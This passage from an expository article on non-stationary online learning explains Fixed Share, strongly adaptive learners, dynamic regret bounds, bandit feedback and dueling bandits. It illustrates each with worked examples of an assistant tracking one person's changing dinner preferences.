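The main drawback is that $m$ has to be chosen in advance. If it is set too low, the learner shares too little weight and recovers slowly after a switch, and if it is set too high, the learner keeps wasting dinners on dishes Ruth no longer wants. Equal sharing also ignores the past, so even if Ruth returns to soup every autumn, soup gets no more of the shared weight than a dish she has never liked. Olivier Bousquet and Warmuth generalised the update so that it can also draw on earlier weights, which suits preferences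 that recur.

### A new learner for every possible starting point

Another approach is to run many learners, each started at a different time. If Ruth's taste changed 20 nights ago, a learner that started 20 nights ago has no outdated evidence. The assistant doesn't need to know when the change happened, because it can give more weight to whichever learners have predicted well.

Elad Hazan and C. Seshadhri used this idea in Follow-the-Leading-History, the algorithm they proposed when they introduced adaptive regret in 2007. It starts a new copy of an ordinary learner in every round, so by round $t$ it runs $t$ copies. They also gave a faster version that keeps only about $\log t$ copies.

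Their guarantee is weak for short stretches. *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (2020) gives the faster version's bound for general convex losses as order $\sqrt{T \log^3 T}$, whatever the length of the stretch. Over 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ alone is 100, so the bound would allow an assistant to be wrong for 100 rounds in a row. No single bound for all stretches can be lower than about $\sqrt{T}$, because a stretch may be the whole period, and no learner can guarantee less there. A stronger guarantee for short stretches therefore has to depend on their length.

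One exception is curved losses, such as squared error, which rise faster the further a choice is from the target. For an important class of them, the adaptive regret of Hazan and Seshadhri's methods grows only with $\log^2 T$. *Dynamic Regret of Strongly Adaptive Methods* (2017) notes that these methods are therefore already strongly adaptive for that class, though not for convex losses in general.

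### The strongly adaptive learner

*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) presents a learner whose regret bound does get smaller for shorter stretches of rounds. It takes any ordinary learner and runs copies of it on intervals whose lengths are powers of two, starting at one round. For example, the intervals of length 2 cover rounds 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and onwards, and those of length 4 cover rounds 4–7, 8–11 and onwards. Each copy starts from scratch at the beginning of its interval, learns only from the rounds inside it, and stops at the end.

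Exactly one interval of each length up to $t$ covers round $t$, so $\lfloor \log_2 t \rfloor + 1$ copies are active in that round. On night 365 the assistant would run nine copies, and the oldest would have started on night 256.

A copy on interval $I$, of length $|I|$, enters with weight

$$\eta_I = \min\left(\frac12, \frac{1}{\sqrt{|I|}}\right)$$

In each round, the learner picks one active copy at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows its advice. It then multiplies the weight of each copy by

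$$1 + \eta_I \times (\text{learner's expected loss} - \text{copy's loss})$$

A copy gains weight when it does better than the learner as a whole and loses weight when it does worse. Copies on long intervals start with less weight, and their weight changes more slowly.

Suppose Ruth wants curry for eleven nights and lasagne from night 12. Each copy recommends the dish she has wanted most often since it started, and a new copy begins with curry. Through night 12, every copy recommends curry, so no weight has changed. On night 13, four copies are active.

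| Copy's interval | Weight on night 13 | Dish it offers | Weight on night 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night 13 | 0.500 | Curry | Stopped |
| Nights 12–13 | 0.500 | Lasagne | Stopped |
| Nights 12–15 | 0.500 | Lasagne | 0.615 |
| Nights 8–15 | 0.354 | Curry | 0.286 |

The copies that offer lasagne hold 1 of the total weight of 1.854, so the assistant offers lasagne with probability 54%, only one night after Ruth's taste changed. She wants lasagne again, so the assistant's expected loss is 0.46. The copy for nights 12–15 lost 0.46 less than the assistant, so its weight becomes $0.5 \times (1 + 0.5 \times 0.46) = 0.615$. The copy for nights 8–15 lost 0.54 more than the assistant, so its weight becomes $0.354 \times (1 - 0.354 \times 0.54) = 0.286$.

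On night 14, however, the probability of lasagne falls to 32%. Two new copies enter with a weight of 0.5 each, and both offer curry because they have no evidence yet. In the experiments in *Online Learning for Changing Environments using Coin Betting*, Jun, Orabona and Wright (2017) deal with this by starting each new copy from the learner's previous decision. Here that would raise the probability of lasagne to 61%.

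The doubling intervals also make the learner start again with nothing on nights 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256, because every earlier copy has stopped by then. In their experiments, Jun and colleagues replaced these intervals with overlapping ones, in which a copy that starts on night 8 runs until night 23. The overlapping intervals performed better for roughly the same computing time.

### Why copies on a few intervals cover every stretch

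Ruth's tastes will not change exactly at multiples of eight, but the proof still works because any stretch of nights splits into a few of the learner's intervals, whose lengths rise to a maximum and then fall. For example, nights 1 to 30 split into intervals of 1, 2, 4, 8, 8, 4, 2 and 1 nights.

Within each interval, the learner's regret is its regret against the copy that runs there plus the copy's own regret against the best fixed option. Each part is at most about the square root of the interval's length, apart from logarithms. On either side of the peak the lengths at least halve from one interval to the next, so their square roots add up to no more than a constant times the square root of the whole stretch. If the base learner has static regret of at most $C\,T^{a}$ after $T$ rounds, with $a$ between 0 and 1, then the regret on any stretch $I$ that ends in round $s$ is at most

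$$\frac{4}{2^{a}-1}\,C\,|I|^{a} + 40\,\log_2(s+1)\,\sqrt{|I|}$$

This also limits tracking regret. A standard that switches $m$ times has $m+1$ stretches, each with one fixed option, and the square roots of their lengths add up to at most $\sqrt{(m+1)T}$. The strongly adaptive learner therefore comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{\log T}$ of the Fixed Share bound without being told how many switches to expect. Jun and colleagues removed that factor with a better rule for weighting the copies.

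They also compared the algorithms in a simulation with 1,000 options and 900 rounds, in which the best option changed after rounds 300 and 600. Averaged over 200 runs, their own method performed best overall, beating the learner of Daniely and colleagues. Fixed Share adapted most slowly, although they had given it the number of rounds and switches. This is probably partly because it divides the shared weight among 1,000 options, so each discarded option keeps very little. Once it had adapted, Fixed Share did about as well as the best method, and it needed less computation than the others.

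### Preferences that move by degrees

Counting switches makes sense for a choice between dishes but not for a preferred level of spice. If Ruth's ideal level moves by 0.01 points a night, that counts as 364 switches in a year, even though the level barely changes from week to week. For preferences on a continuous scale, theorists use the path length $P$, the total distance the standard moves. The variation budget in the NS-DPO analysis limits the same kind of total.

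Ruth's steady drift has a path length of 3.64 points over the year. A single jump of 3.64 points, the average large move in the study of planned events, has the same path length. Any bound that depends only on $P$ is therefore the same for both.

The standard learner here is online gradient descent, which moves its choice a fixed step in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. If the allowed choices are at most $D$ apart and the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, its dynamic regret with step size $\eta$ is at most

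$$\frac{D^2 + 2DP}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta L^2 T}{2}$$

as Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, derives. A larger step acts like a shorter memory, reducing the first term and increasing the second. The best step size gives a bound of $L\sqrt{T(D^2 + 2DP)}$, which is of order $\sqrt{T(1+P)}$. It depends on $P$, which nobody knows in advance.

The ADER algorithm avoids this problem by running several copies of gradient descent, with step sizes that double from one copy to the next. It averages their choices, giving more weight to copies that have done well. Over $T$ rounds it needs only about $\log T$ copies, because one of the step sizes is within a factor of two of the best. Its regret bound has the same order as that of gradient descent with the best step size, apart from a very slowly growing term, and no algorithm can achieve a better order for convex losses in general.

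If spice is measured on a seven-point scale and the loss is the distance from Ruth's ideal, $D$ is 6 and $L$ is 1. Gradient descent with the ideal step size has a regret bound of about 170 points over the year, or 0.47 points a night. ADER's bound is 1.34 points a night. This is a weak guarantee, because an assistant that always chose the middle of the scale would never be off by more than 3 points.

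Regret can grow more slowly when the loss is curved. If the loss is the squared distance from Ruth's ideal, for example, small errors in tracking it add very little loss. Dheeraj Baby and Yu-Xiang Wang showed in 2021 and 2022 that the best possible dynamic regret for curved losses is of order $1 + T^{1/3}P^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. For Ruth's year of drift, this is about 18, compared with 41 for $\sqrt{T(1+P)}$, though both figures leave out constants.

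If her taste keeps drifting at a constant speed $d$, $P$ is about $dT$, and the curved rate becomes $d^{2/3}$ per night. The average regret settles at a level above zero that depends on $d$. The smallest expected squared error in the spice example was also proportional to $d^{2/3}$, but the curved rate holds for any sequence of losses of the right shape, not only for steady drift with random noise.

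### Good on every stretch but not good at tracking

Researchers had only partial evidence that a learner that does well on every stretch of nights also does well over the whole year against a changing benchmark. Many believed it, and a standard textbook by Hazan described regret over intervals as the more general measure. *Dynamic Regret of Strongly Adaptive Methods* derived a bound on dynamic regret from interval regret, but only against the best choice in each round, and the bound depended on how much the losses themselves changed. For other sequences, the known argument gave a rate of $T^{2/3}P^{1/3}$, worse than the optimal $\sqrt{TP}$. *Efficient Methods for Non-stationary Online Learning* (2023) still called the relationship between the two kinds of regret "generally unclear" for convex problems.

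Wang and colleagues refuted the belief in September 2026. In their counterexample for convex losses, the allowed choices form a disc. The target switches between two nearby points, one just left of the top of the disc and one just right, and stays at each for a long block of rounds. The loss measures how far a choice falls short in the direction of the current target.

A guarantee for short stretches allows regret of $\sqrt{|I|}$ on each one, which adds up over many stretches. Long stretches include both targets, and because the edge of the disc is curved, no single allowed choice is perfect for both. Even the best fixed choice then loses a little in every round, so a learner that only matches it still accumulates dynamic regret. When the distance between the targets is set to balance these two sources of regret, some decisions keep regret within $\sqrt{|I|}$ on every stretch but have dynamic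 regret of order $P^{2/5}T^{3/5}$. A similar construction for curved losses gives $P^{3/5}T^{2/5}$, where the optimal rate is $P^{2/3}T^{1/3}$.

Any argument that uses only interval guarantees amounts to covering the period with weighted intervals, so that the weights on each round add up to 1. Wang and colleagues proved that the best such covering gives exactly the worst dynamic regret that the guarantees permit, so the problem isn't specific to one method of proof.

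Haipeng Luo and Robert Schapire showed in 2015 that the implication does hold when the learner chooses from a finite list of options by setting a probability for each. Suppose the standard moves from 80% curry and 20% lasagne to 60% curry and 40% lasagne. This is the same as ending a piece of weight 0.2 on curry and starting one of weight 0.2 on lasagne. Each piece stays on one dish over a stretch of nights, so an interval guarantee applies to it directly, and the number of pieces grows only with the path length.

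Wang and colleagues extended this argument for linear losses to any region with flat sides and corners, even if its edges are slightly rounded. The constant depends on the shape and becomes useless for a polygon with so many sides that it is nearly a circle. For curved losses, Baby and Wang had already proved the implication for box-shaped regions, where each quantity has its own range.

Most of an assistant's decisions are of these kinds. Ruth's dinner comes from a list, and spice, price and portion size each have their own range. The counterexample is more relevant to a learner that limits the length of its reward parameter vector, since the allowed vectors then form a ball. Even there, the effect is small over one person's lifetime. Up to constants, the rate in the disc example is $(T/P)^{1/10}$ times the optimal rate. With a path length of 1, this factor is about 1.8 after 365 rounds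 and 4 after a million.

Wang and colleagues also showed how to turn a learner with optimal interval regret into one with optimal dynamic regret. Their wrapper runs the learner on a ball twice as wide as one that encloses the allowed region. If the learner proposes a point outside the region, the wrapper plays the nearest allowed point. It then gives the learner a modified loss, corrected to remove any apparent benefit from moving further outside.

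The larger ball helps because the proof can then use fixed choices from outside the allowed region. A point slightly outside the disc can match both targets, which removes the error that caused the trouble on long stretches. The new learner achieves the optimal rates for convex and curved losses, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing $P$. It works for any closed, bounded convex region. For an important class of curved losses, no earlier efficient method was this general while keeping every decision inside the region.

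### What the bounds guarantee over a year of dinners

The bound of Daniely and colleagues contains the term $40\log_2(s+1)\sqrt{|I|}$. For two dishes over the first 365 nights, this term is about 6,500 mistakes, but an assistant can make at most 365. The table shows how many nights, counting from the first, must pass before this part of each bound falls below the number of nights. The table leaves out the regret of the copies themselves, and including it would make every figure larger.

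| Learner | Cost of combining the copies | Nights needed |
|---|---|---|
| Daniely and colleagues | $40\log_2(s+1)\sqrt{\lvert I\rvert}$ | 588,000 (1,600 years) |
| Jun and colleagues | $8\sqrt{\lvert I\rvert(7\ln s+5)}$ | 4,040 (11 years) |
| Orabona, about $\log t$ copies | $10\sqrt{\lvert I\rvert\ln(e(s+1)^4+1)}+1$ | 3,350 (9 years) |
| Orabona, a new copy every night | $\sqrt{2\lvert I\rvert\ln(2e\lvert I\rvert+1)}+1$ | 10 |

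Most of the large improvement in the later bounds comes from abandoning the doubling intervals. Theorists introduced those intervals to reduce computation, which matters over millions of rounds. For Ruth, starting a new copy every night means 365 very small programs by the end of the year, which any phone could run. The sparse intervals therefore make her guarantee far worse while saving almost no computation.

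A regret bound below the number of nights is also a low standard. With two dishes, an assistant that tossed a coin would be wrong half the time, so its regret could never exceed half the length of the stretch. Near the end of the year, the bound for starting a new copy of the learner every night is higher than it was at the start, because there are more copies to choose from. If the base learner is a standard one with regret of at most $2\sqrt{T\ln 2}$, the combined bound is lower than the coin's only for stretches of about 220 nights or more. Someone whose tastes change every seven to fourteen months would benefit little from this guarantee.

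Fixed Share gives a much better guarantee when the designer decides in advance which length of stretch matters. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that, with $\eta$ and $\alpha$ set for stretches of up to $\tau$ rounds, its regret on any of them is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{2}\,\ln(eN\tau)}$$

For two dishes and 30 nights, this is 8.7 mistakes, compared with 15 from choosing by coin flip. Picking 30 nights is much like picking a memory length, and a designer could get either wrong in the same way.

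Noise makes even this bound less useful. If Ruth's preference is 80/20, predicting the better dish each night would be wrong on about 6 nights in 30, and the bound allows Fixed Share 8.7 more mistakes. The total of 14.7 is barely better than the 15 expected from flipping a coin. For a 60/40 preference the total is 20.7, which is worse than a coin. In practice Fixed Share would usually do much better, since Ruth isn't choosing her dinners to make it fail.

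The theory is more useful as a guide to design. Instead of dishes, Fixed Share could weigh three trackers of Ruth's tastes, with memories of 5, 15 and 60 answers. The assistant would follow whichever had predicted her best lately, and the sharing step would keep some weight on the others so that the assistant could switch to them quickly. This addresses a problem left open by discounting: nobody knows in advance how fast her tastes will change. With three trackers and one switch between them in a year, the bound is only 52 mistakes more than the total from using the best tracker before the switch and the best one after it.

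## What can be guaranteed when the assistant sees only choices

The bounds for Fixed Share and the strongly adaptive learner assume that the assistant finds out each night how Ruth would have rated every dish. Usually it finds out only how she rated the dish it served. If Ruth gives tonight's curry six out of ten, the assistant still doesn't know whether she would have given lasagne a four or a nine. Theorists call this bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler who pulls one lever doesn't see what the others would have paid.

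Bandit feedback makes some changes much harder to notice than others. If Ruth stops liking curry, the assistant learns this when it next serves curry. But if she comes to love lasagne while liking curry as much as before, her reactions to curry stay the same, and the assistant can find out only by serving lasagne.

### A neglected dish that becomes the best

With full feedback, the learner designed by Daniely and colleagues has regret of order $\sqrt{\tau}$ on any stretch of $\tau$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. They proved that this guarantee has no useful counterpart under bandit feedback, where no learner can guarantee regret of order $\tau^{1-\varepsilon}$ on every such stretch for any $\varepsilon > 0$, even with only two options.

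The proof uses a learner's good overall record to show that it has a weakness. Suppose that for 400 nights curry has a loss of 0.5 and lasagne a loss of 1. Each lasagne adds 0.5 to the regret, so a learner whose total regret is at most 5 serves lasagne at most ten times on average. Divide the 400 nights into 20 blocks of 20. In at least one block, the expected number of lasagnes is at most 0.5, so there is at least a 50% chance that the learner serves none in that block.

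Now suppose that lasagne's loss drops to 0 during that block alone. A learner that serves no lasagne there gets the same feedback as if nothing had changed, so it keeps serving curry and loses 0.5 a night for 20 nights. Its expected regret on the block is therefore at least 5, a quarter of the block's length. In general, a learner with total regret of at most $k$ over $T$ rounds has such a block of about $T/(4k)$ rounds.

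The learner could avoid this by serving lasagne at least once in every short block. But if lasagne never improves, one serving every ten nights adds an average of 0.05 a night to the regret for as long as the learner runs. The whole period also counts as a stretch, so the learner's regret over it would grow in proportion to its length.

Tracking regret can still be bounded because it is totalled over the whole period, so a few missed opportunities make little difference. Daniely and colleagues note that a standard conversion of Fixed Share to bandit feedback has tracking regret of order $\sqrt{TmN(\ln N + \ln T)}$ for $N$ options and $m$ switches. Ignoring constants, this is about 173 for ten dishes, one switch and 365 nights, compared with 55 if the assistant saw the result for every dish.

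### One extra observation a night

A single additional observation per round is enough to restore the strongly adaptive guarantee. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Regret for Bandits Made Possible*, let the learner play one option and look up the loss of another, which it chooses before seeing any results. Only the option it plays counts towards its loss. Their algorithm, StABL, has expected regret on every stretch $I$ of order

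$$\sqrt{n\,|I|\,\log n}\,(\log T)^{1.5}$$

for $n$ options, or $\sqrt{n|I|}$ apart from logarithms. In the lasagne example, the learner could serve curry every night and check on lasagne for free.

StABL runs copies of a bandit algorithm on intervals whose lengths are powers of two, much like the learner of Daniely and colleagues. Each copy assigns a probability to every dish. StABL chooses what to serve by mixing these probabilities, giving more weight to copies that have done well. It chooses what to observe in a separate draw and updates its weights using only that observation, ignoring the result of the dish it served.

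The separation keeps the loss estimates from varying too widely. Bandit algorithms correct for missing observations by dividing each observed loss by the probability of observing it. Suppose the learner observes lasagne with a probability of 5% and finds a loss of 0.6. It records 12 for lasagne that night, and 0 on every night it observes something else. These estimates are correct on average, but they swing between 0 and 12. If the learner could observe only what it served, the probability of observing a rarely served dish might fall to 1%, and the estimates would swing between 0 and 60.

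StABL therefore samples the dishes it observes from a more even mixture. Half of the mixture is the average of the copies' probabilities, regardless of how well each copy has done. The other half favours any dish that at least one copy rates highly. Observing dishes uniformly at random would also work, but the bound would be larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$.

Ruth's assistant could imitate the extra observation by serving curry and asking how she would have rated lasagne tonight, but her answer would need to be as reliable as a rating of a dish she had eaten. The extra observation is easier to get in the setting Lu and colleagues had in mind, where the options are configurations of a machine-learning system and a computer can test another one.

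StABL needs the actual loss, and a pairwise comparison can't substitute for it because it shows only which dish Ruth prefers. A comparison also puts both dishes in front of her, and the usual definition of regret counts both. Comparing curry with lasagne every night would reveal when lasagne improved, but the assistant would incur regret for offering lasagne on all the other nights. Comparing curry with itself adds no regret but gives the assistant no information. The argument of Daniely and colleagues therefore applies to comparisons too.

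### Dueling bandits

Theorists call learning from comparisons the dueling bandit problem. In each round the learner offers two of $K$ options and sees which one wins. A preference matrix gives the chance that the option in each row beats the option in each column. Ruth's matrix might look like this.

| | Curry | Lasagne | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Curry** | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| **Lasagne** | 20% | 50% | 70% |
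| **Soup** | 10% | 30% | 50% |

Curry is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option more than half the time. The Bradley-Terry model always produces a matrix with a Condorcet winner unless options tie for first place, but other matrices may not have one.

Let $P_t(a,b)$ be the chance that $a$ beats $b$ in round $t$, and let $\delta_t(a,b) = P_t(a,b) - \tfrac12$ be the margin. If $w_t$ is the current winner and the learner offers $x_t$ and $y_t$, its dynamic regret is

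$$\frac12 \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[\delta_t(w_t, x_t) + \delta_t(w_t, y_t)\bigr]$$

Offering lasagne and soup gives a loss of $(0.3+0.4)/2 = 0.35$, and offering curry and lasagne gives a loss of 0.15. The learner's maximum loss in one round is 0.5.

*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) gave the first efficient algorithm with optimal bounds for this problem. It runs two bandit learners against each other, one picking the first dish and the other picking the second. Each gets a reward of 1 when Ruth prefers its dish, so both move towards the dish that is hardest to beat. As in Fixed Share, every dish keeps a little weight, so a dish that becomes the new favourite can regain weight quickly.

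If the best option stays the same within each of $S$ stretches, the dynamic regret is of order $\sqrt{SKT}$, up to logarithmic factors. For gradual drift, Saha and Gupta use a variation budget $V$, which sums the largest change in any entry of the matrix over all rounds. The bound is then of order $V^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. They proved that no algorithm can improve on either bound by more than logarithmic factors.

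Both results require the designer to know the amount of drift in advance. If $S$ is unknown, the first bound rises to $S\sqrt{KT}$, which is three times as large when there are nine stretches. Shen and colleagues' bound for their time-aware recommender has a similar requirement, because the best interval between restarts depends on how far the preferences move.

### When nobody knows how much drift to expect

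With full feedback, a learner can run many copies with different settings and follow whichever does best. This is difficult with bandit feedback because only the copy the learner follows gets direct evidence about its own choice. Rumi, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem for one class of problems in *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits*. In each round they pick one of several algorithms uniformly at random, play its choice and give the feedback to it alone. They use algorithms that lose almost nothing relative to the zero vector, so the badly tuned ones do little harm. The combination achieves the optimal rate without knowing the number of switches.

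The proof requires a numerical loss that is linear in the choice, and it assumes that the choice can be any vector, however large. Ruth's dinner comes from a menu and her feedback is a comparison, so the result doesn't apply to her.

Kleine Buening and Saha solved the problem for comparisons with ANACONDA, an algorithm that needs no information about drift and whose bound depends only on how often the winner changes. If Ruth's favourite is always curry but her choice between lasagne and soup reverses every night, her preference matrix changes nightly, but the bound is unaffected because curry remains the winner. Saha and Gupta's bound also depends on the number of changes in the winner if the designer compares the learner with the winner, but their algorithm needs that number as an input.

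ANACONDA compares random pairs from a list of good dishes and removes a dish once another has clearly beaten it over some period. It occasionally starts a "replay", a phase in which the removed dishes return. Without replays, it would never detect that a removed dish had become the favourite. When no good dishes remain on the list, it infers that preferences have changed and starts again.

ANACONDA's dynamic regret is of order $K\sqrt{ST}$, up to logarithmic factors. It needs a lot of data, because it removes a dish only if the estimated margins add up to more than $C\log(T)\,K\sqrt{\max(n, K^2)}$ over about $n$ rounds. With $C = 1$ and two dishes, the threshold for a full year is about 225. The true margins can add up to at most 182.5, so the assistant would still offer both dishes equally often at the end of the year unless a chance run of answers pushed the estimated total over the threshold.

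### Changes that matter and changes that don't

Counting how often the winner changes can still exaggerate the difficulty. If Ruth has a cold and prefers soup for a week, or if curry and lasagne swap first place while remaining almost equally good, an assistant that ignores the change loses very little.

A significant shift is a change too costly to ignore. An option $a$ has significant regret over the rounds from $r$ to $s$ if its margins of defeat against the current winner add up to at least the following threshold:

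$$\sum_{t=r}^{s} \delta_t(w_t, a) \ge \sqrt{K(s-r)}$$

A significant shift occurs once every option has, since the last shift, had a stretch over which offering it would have caused serious loss. Until then, at least one option is "safe", meaning the learner could have kept offering it without such a loss.

The threshold for significant regret is fairly high. With ten dishes, a dish that loses to the winner 80% of the time adds 0.3 regret a night and takes about 111 nights to reach the threshold. A dish that loses 60% of the time takes about 1,000 nights. A week-long preference for soup is therefore far too short to count.

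Joe Suk and Samory Kpotufe showed in 2022 that a learner with numerical rewards can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{KLT}$ without knowing $L$, the number of stretches between significant shifts. *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits*, from 2025, extends this tracking to infinitely many options by sampling a subset of them. An assistant that could ignore every harmless change in this way would be very useful to Ruth, but whether it can do so using comparisons depends on the structure of her preferences.

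### Two matrices that turn drift into noise

Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, proved that it is impossible in general, even with only three options and a clear winner in every round. They used these two matrices for options A, B and C, in that order:

$$P^{+} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12+\varepsilon & 1 \\ \tfrac12-\varepsilon & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12+\varepsilon \\ 0 & \tfrac12-\varepsilon & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} \qquad P^{-} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12-\varepsilon & 0 \\ \tfrac12+\varepsilon & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12-\varepsilon \\ 1 & \tfrac12+\varepsilon & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

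Under $P^+$, A is the winner and always beats C. A and C swap roles under $P^-$. B comes second under both, losing to the winner by only $\varepsilon$.

Each night a fair coin decides which matrix describes Ruth's preferences. If $\varepsilon$ is less than $1/\sqrt{T}$, B never accumulates significant regret, so no significant shift occurs. An assistant with this information could always offer B and keep its total regret below $\sqrt{T}$, or about 19 over a year.

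But the assistant cannot identify B. If it compares A with C, A always wins on half the nights and always loses on the other half, so A's overall chance of winning is $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = \tfrac12$. If it compares A with B, A's chance is $\tfrac12(\tfrac12+\varepsilon) + \tfrac12(\tfrac12-\varepsilon) = \tfrac12$. Comparing B with C gives the same result. Every answer is a fair coin flip, whichever pair the assistant offers and however many answers it has collected. Ruth has a strong preference between A and C every night, but the assistant cannot distinguish her answers from those of someone who is indifferent and answers at random.

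The rest of the proof counts the places each option gets. The assistant fills two places a night, or $2T$ in all. Giving a place to A or C adds 1/8 to the regret on average, because that option is the wrong extreme on half the nights, with a margin of 1/2, and the regret formula halves the margin. If $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_C$ are the expected numbers of places each option gets, the regret is at least $(n_A + n_C)/8$.

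For a second user, B and C swap roles, so C is the safe option. This user's answers are also fair coin flips, so the assistant makes the same offers with the same probabilities, and its regret is at least $(n_A + n_B)/8$. The regrets with the two users add up to at least $(n_A+n_B+n_C)/8 = 2T/8 = T/4$, so the assistant has regret of at least $T/8$ with at least one of them. This bound grows in proportion to time and is about 46 after a year.

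This example depends on preferences that change about every other night, so it doesn't contradict the bounds based on $S$ or $V$, which are useless at that rate of change. If Ruth's favourite changes once a year, those bounds still hold. An assistant might also avoid the problem by keeping a separate record for each kind of night, if it could observe what distinguishes them, such as whether she has been to the gym.

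### Do people's preferences have the required order?

Suk and Agarwal also showed when the $\sqrt{KLT}$ rate is achievable. In every round, there must be a ranking of the options such that, whenever $i$ ranks above $j$ and $j$ above $k$, two conditions hold:

$$\delta(i,k) \ge \max\{\delta(i,j),\,\delta(j,k)\} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta(i,k) \le \delta(i,j) + \delta(j,k)$$

Strong stochastic transitivity means that a wider gap in the ranking can't produce a smaller margin. The stochastic triangle inequality means that the margin across two steps can't exceed the sum of the margins for each step. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both conditions.

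People can easily violate either one. Ruth might not notice the difference between mild and medium curry, or between medium and hot, but always notice the difference between mild and hot. Her margins would then be 0, 0 and 0.5, which violate the triangle inequality in the same way as the two matrices above.

Preferences can also violate strong transitivity. Suppose Ruth can have a large curry, a small curry or lasagne. She always takes the large curry over the small one at the same price, but she is almost evenly torn between lasagne and either curry. Strong transitivity requires her to prefer the large curry to lasagne at least as strongly as she prefers it to the small curry, but her preference for it over lasagne is much weaker. Suk and Agarwal built a second version of their proof from matrices of this form, in which the safe option takes the place of lasagne. Both conditions are therefore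 necessary for their guarantee.

The conditions are most plausible when options differ in one respect that Ruth can judge easily, such as price, but dinners differ in many. In a later paper, *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024), Suk and Agarwal call the two conditions "arguably unrealistic" and propose a weaker one. It requires only that one option does at least as well against every opponent as any other option does, so the rest can form cycles. The preferences in both violations above meet this condition, but the guarantee is weaker.

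Another approach is to change the definition of the best option. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) points out that cyclic preferences may have no Condorcet winner. They still have a Borda winner, the option with the highest average chance of beating an option drawn at random. The drawback is that the Borda winner depends on which other options are available. If Ruth chooses curry over lasagne 51% of the time, curry over soup 51% of the time, and lasagne over soup every time, the Borda winner is lasagne, even though she slightly prefers curry to it.

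The table shows the size of each bound, leaving out constants and logarithms, for ten dishes, 365 nights and one change of favourite. For the variation budget, the largest change in the matrix is from 80% to 20%.

| Result | Condition on preferences | Order of the bound | Must know the drift? | Ruth's year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and Gupta, switches | A winner in every round | $\sqrt{SKT}$ | Yes | 85 |
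| Saha and Gupta, gradual drift | A winner in every round | $V^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | Yes | 93 |
| Kleine Buening and Saha | A winner in every round | $K\sqrt{ST}$ | No | 270 |
| Suk and Agarwal, 2023 | Both ordering conditions | $\sqrt{KLT}$ | No | 85 |
| Suk and Agarwal, 2024 | One option does best against every opponent | $K^{2/3}S^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | No | 299 |
| Suk and Agarwal, 2024, Borda | None | $K^{1/3}S^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | No | 139 |

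In the 2024 results, $S$ counts only changes large enough to matter, and the Borda figure measures a different kind of regret. For the other bounds, the worst possible total regret is 182.5, so bounds of 270 and 299 guarantee nothing. The rest are also useless over a year once the omitted logarithms are included. The 2023 bound, for example, contains $\log^3 T$, which is about 205 for $T = 365$.

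### What it costs to keep checking

Suk and Agarwal's 2023 algorithm, METASWIFT, performs much better in simulation than its bound suggests. Each night it compares a candidate dish with a random dish from those still in contention. It replaces the candidate when another dish has clearly beaten the sequence of recent candidates, so it never has to rank all the dishes. It also schedules replays at random, starting a replay of $m$ rounds with probability $1/\sqrt{m \times \text{rounds since the last restart}}$. For example, 100 nights after a restart, a replay of 16 nights begins with a probability of 2.5%.

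The experiment tested the method on ten options over 50,000 rounds. Preferences followed a Bradley-Terry model, with each option beating the one ranked just below it 67% of the time. Interleaved Filtering, an older method for fixed preferences, permanently discards losing options.

| Method | Regret with no changes | Regret with four changes |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filtering | 140 | 14,142 |
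| METASWIFT | 3,048 | 3,346 |
| ANACONDA | 4,863 | 5,331 |
| Random pairs | 18,688 | 18,684 |

Replays helped METASWIFT when preferences changed but added regret when they stayed fixed. Its regret was less than a quarter of Interleaved Filtering's when preferences changed four times, and about 22 times as high when they never changed. The simulated users satisfied both ordering conditions by construction, so the test doesn't show how METASWIFT would perform with people who violate them.

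A simple calculation shows how much checking Ruth would have to put up with. Suppose the assistant serves her apparent favourite most nights, but with probability $\gamma$ it serves one of the other $K-1$ dishes at random. If her favourite changes $m$ times and one serving is enough to recognise the new one, each change goes unnoticed for $(K-1)/\gamma$ nights on average. With a loss of 1 for each wrong dish, the total is about

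$$\gamma T + \frac{m(K-1)}{\gamma}$$

The best rate is $\gamma = \sqrt{m(K-1)/T}$, which gives a total of $2\sqrt{m(K-1)T}$. For one change in a year and two dishes, the assistant should check on 5% of nights. These checks would give Ruth about 19 dinners she didn't want, and she would get 19 more before the assistant noticed the change. With ten dishes, the rate rises to 16% and each count rises to 57. If noise meant the assistant needed six servings to recognise a change, the total for two dishes would rise from 38 to 94.

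*Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (Qian and Wei, 2026) describes the same dilemma. With two options and $S$ stretches, a learner generally has to check at a rate of about $\sqrt{S/T}$ to follow changes well, but checking more often than about $1/\sqrt{T}$ can add too much regret if nothing improves. Qian and Wei found that a learner can sometimes avoid the dilemma, because finding that a neglected option has become better makes up for the losses from frequent checks. Their algorithm achieves the best possible rates for static and dynamic regret together, provided that losses are free of noise, the number of changes is known, and the changes don't depend on what the learner does.

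The last condition is essential, because Qian and Wei proved that no learner can achieve both rates if an option can become good and then turn bad as soon as the learner finds it. Ruth's cravings may work like this. She might badly want lasagne for two weeks but lose interest after a single serving. The assistant would then miss most of the craving and gain almost nothing by discovering it.

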